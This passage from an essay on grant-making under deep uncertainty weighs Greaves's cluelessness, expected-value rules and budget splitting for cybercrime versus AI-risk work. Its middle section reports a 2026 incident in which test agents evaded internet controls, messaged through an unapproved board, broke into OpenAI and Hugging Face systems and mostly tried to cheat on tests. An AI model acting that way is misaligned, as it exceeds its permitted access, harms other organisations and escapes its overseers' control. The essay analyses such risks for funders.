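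Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It occurs when there are real reasons to think one action's long-run effects are better than another's, real reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity whose bednets save children from malaria but also change the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that this change is good and that it is bad, and its effect could be larger than the direct benefit.

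General measures have the same difficulty, even when their immediate benefit is well measured. If a foundation pays to update rural hospitals' software, governments and software companies may feel less pressure to do it for every hospital. Greaves mentions Emily Clough's similar worry that foreign donors who fund health services may make governments less likely to provide their own. Safer online payments might also lead people to hand more of their money to AI agents sooner, which could turn out well or badly.

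It is also uncertain whether work on catastrophic AI risk will have its intended effect. Better methods of controlling AI might prevent a disaster, or they might lead companies to deploy dangerous systems earlier. Safeguards that prevent small AI accidents may also remove the warnings that would have led to stricter rules.

Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that updating hospital software is worth 5 on two reasonable sets of assumptions, while research on controlling AI is worth 8 on one and −2 on the other. A liberal rule permits any option unless some alternative is better on every set of assumptions, so the funder may choose either and gets no guidance. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better on any set, so the funder may choose neither, which makes the rule impossible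 to follow. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical reply that a rational person should just settle on some probabilities and act on them.

Cluelessness doesn't clearly favour either kind of work. Cowen argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue despite great uncertainty about the long run. This supports measures such as payment delays, which have at least one effect whose direction is clear. On the other side, Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* reports Greaves's suggestion that donors focus on projects aimed at the long term from the start. But that aim doesn't guarantee a good result, and the people running a project whose main effect is decades away may never learn that it has gone wrong.

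### What the agents' break-in shows

A risk can become less speculative within a few months. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says that today's AI capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

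Outsiders have checked part of this account. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The incident is good evidence that AI agents can evade technical limits, cooperate through channels nobody approved and attack another company without any person telling them to. Before 2026, a sceptic could have treated all of this as hypothetical. But the incident was not loss of control as defined here, which requires that people cannot stop the system. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, when it noticed what was happening.

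There is also no sign that the agents wanted to cause a disaster. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board, 93 per cent had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Some agents refused to take part. A harmless motive is only partly reassuring, because a more capable system could do much more damage while pursuing an equally trivial goal.

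OpenAI had run the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. It later found that its ChatGPT settings could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such tests. It also says its usual monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. If so, the incident is evidence that ordinary precautions work, as well as evidence of danger. But these are the company's own tests, run when it already knew what to look for.

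How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on what they believed before. Suppose a sceptic thought a catastrophe required four steps:

- agents get past their controls
- people can't stop them after noticing
- the agents are able to do enormous damage
- they actually do it

If the sceptic gave each step a 1 in 10 chance, assuming the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four was 1 in 10,000. After July, the first step is close to certain, so the chance of all four rises to about 1 in 1,000. Someone who had already put the first step at 9 in 10 would barely change their estimate. The incident is much weaker evidence about the other three steps, and it doesn't show whether any particular research grant would help.

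Better evidence can also make an estimate more precise. If research cut the speculative project's error SD from 3 to 2 and left its estimate at 4, the median would rise from 2.5 to 6.3 times typical, the same as the measured project's. But research could just as well lower the estimate.

### Ways to decide without better numbers

A funder could maximise expected value after adjusting every estimate towards a prior. Ord thought the debate over Karnofsky's post was about how to calculate expected value, since hardly anyone disputed the goal of maximising it. The main objection is that the choice may then depend on the far end of a prior that nobody can check. In the example, excluding projects more than 100 times as good as a typical one was enough to reverse the ranking. Amodei read Karnofsky as accepting expected value as a goal but doubting that explicit formulas are a reliable way to pursue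 it.

A more cautious funder might cap the weight of probabilities that have little evidence behind them. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends the underlying intuition that one should hesitate more over an action when the reasoning for it is less certain, even if the stated probability is the same. But any particular cap is arbitrary, and applicants can get past it by combining small grants into a large programme. A flat reduction for weak evidence doesn't work well either. Cutting the speculative estimate by 90 per cent would still leave it at 1,000 times typical, while shrinkage brought the median down to 2.5.

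Dividing the budget keeps the funder from relying entirely on one view. Greaves describes donors who hedge in a similar way, by giving a significant amount but much less than they would if they felt sure their giving did good. But the funder still has to decide how large each share should be. If ordinary crime and AI risk get equal shares, AI gets half the money. If the funder counts AI misuse and loss of control as separate causes, AI gets two-thirds, although the risks are the same. Choosing the shares on better grounds requires the same uncertain estimates that the funder wanted to avoid.

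The remaining option is to gather evidence first, which can be valuable when the answer would change the decision, as it could for AI-enabled cybercrime. Karnofsky complained that people who take rough estimates literally have little reason to investigate the projects they rate highest, which most need investigation. He found that the more GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unjustified optimism it uncovered. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that GiveWell had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of estimates for aid.

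The main objection to waiting for evidence is that it may arrive too late. A trial can show within a year whether payment delays reduce fraud, but the only conclusive evidence that an AI catastrophe was possible might be the catastrophe itself. Earlier signs help only if somebody understands them and acts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what it meant.
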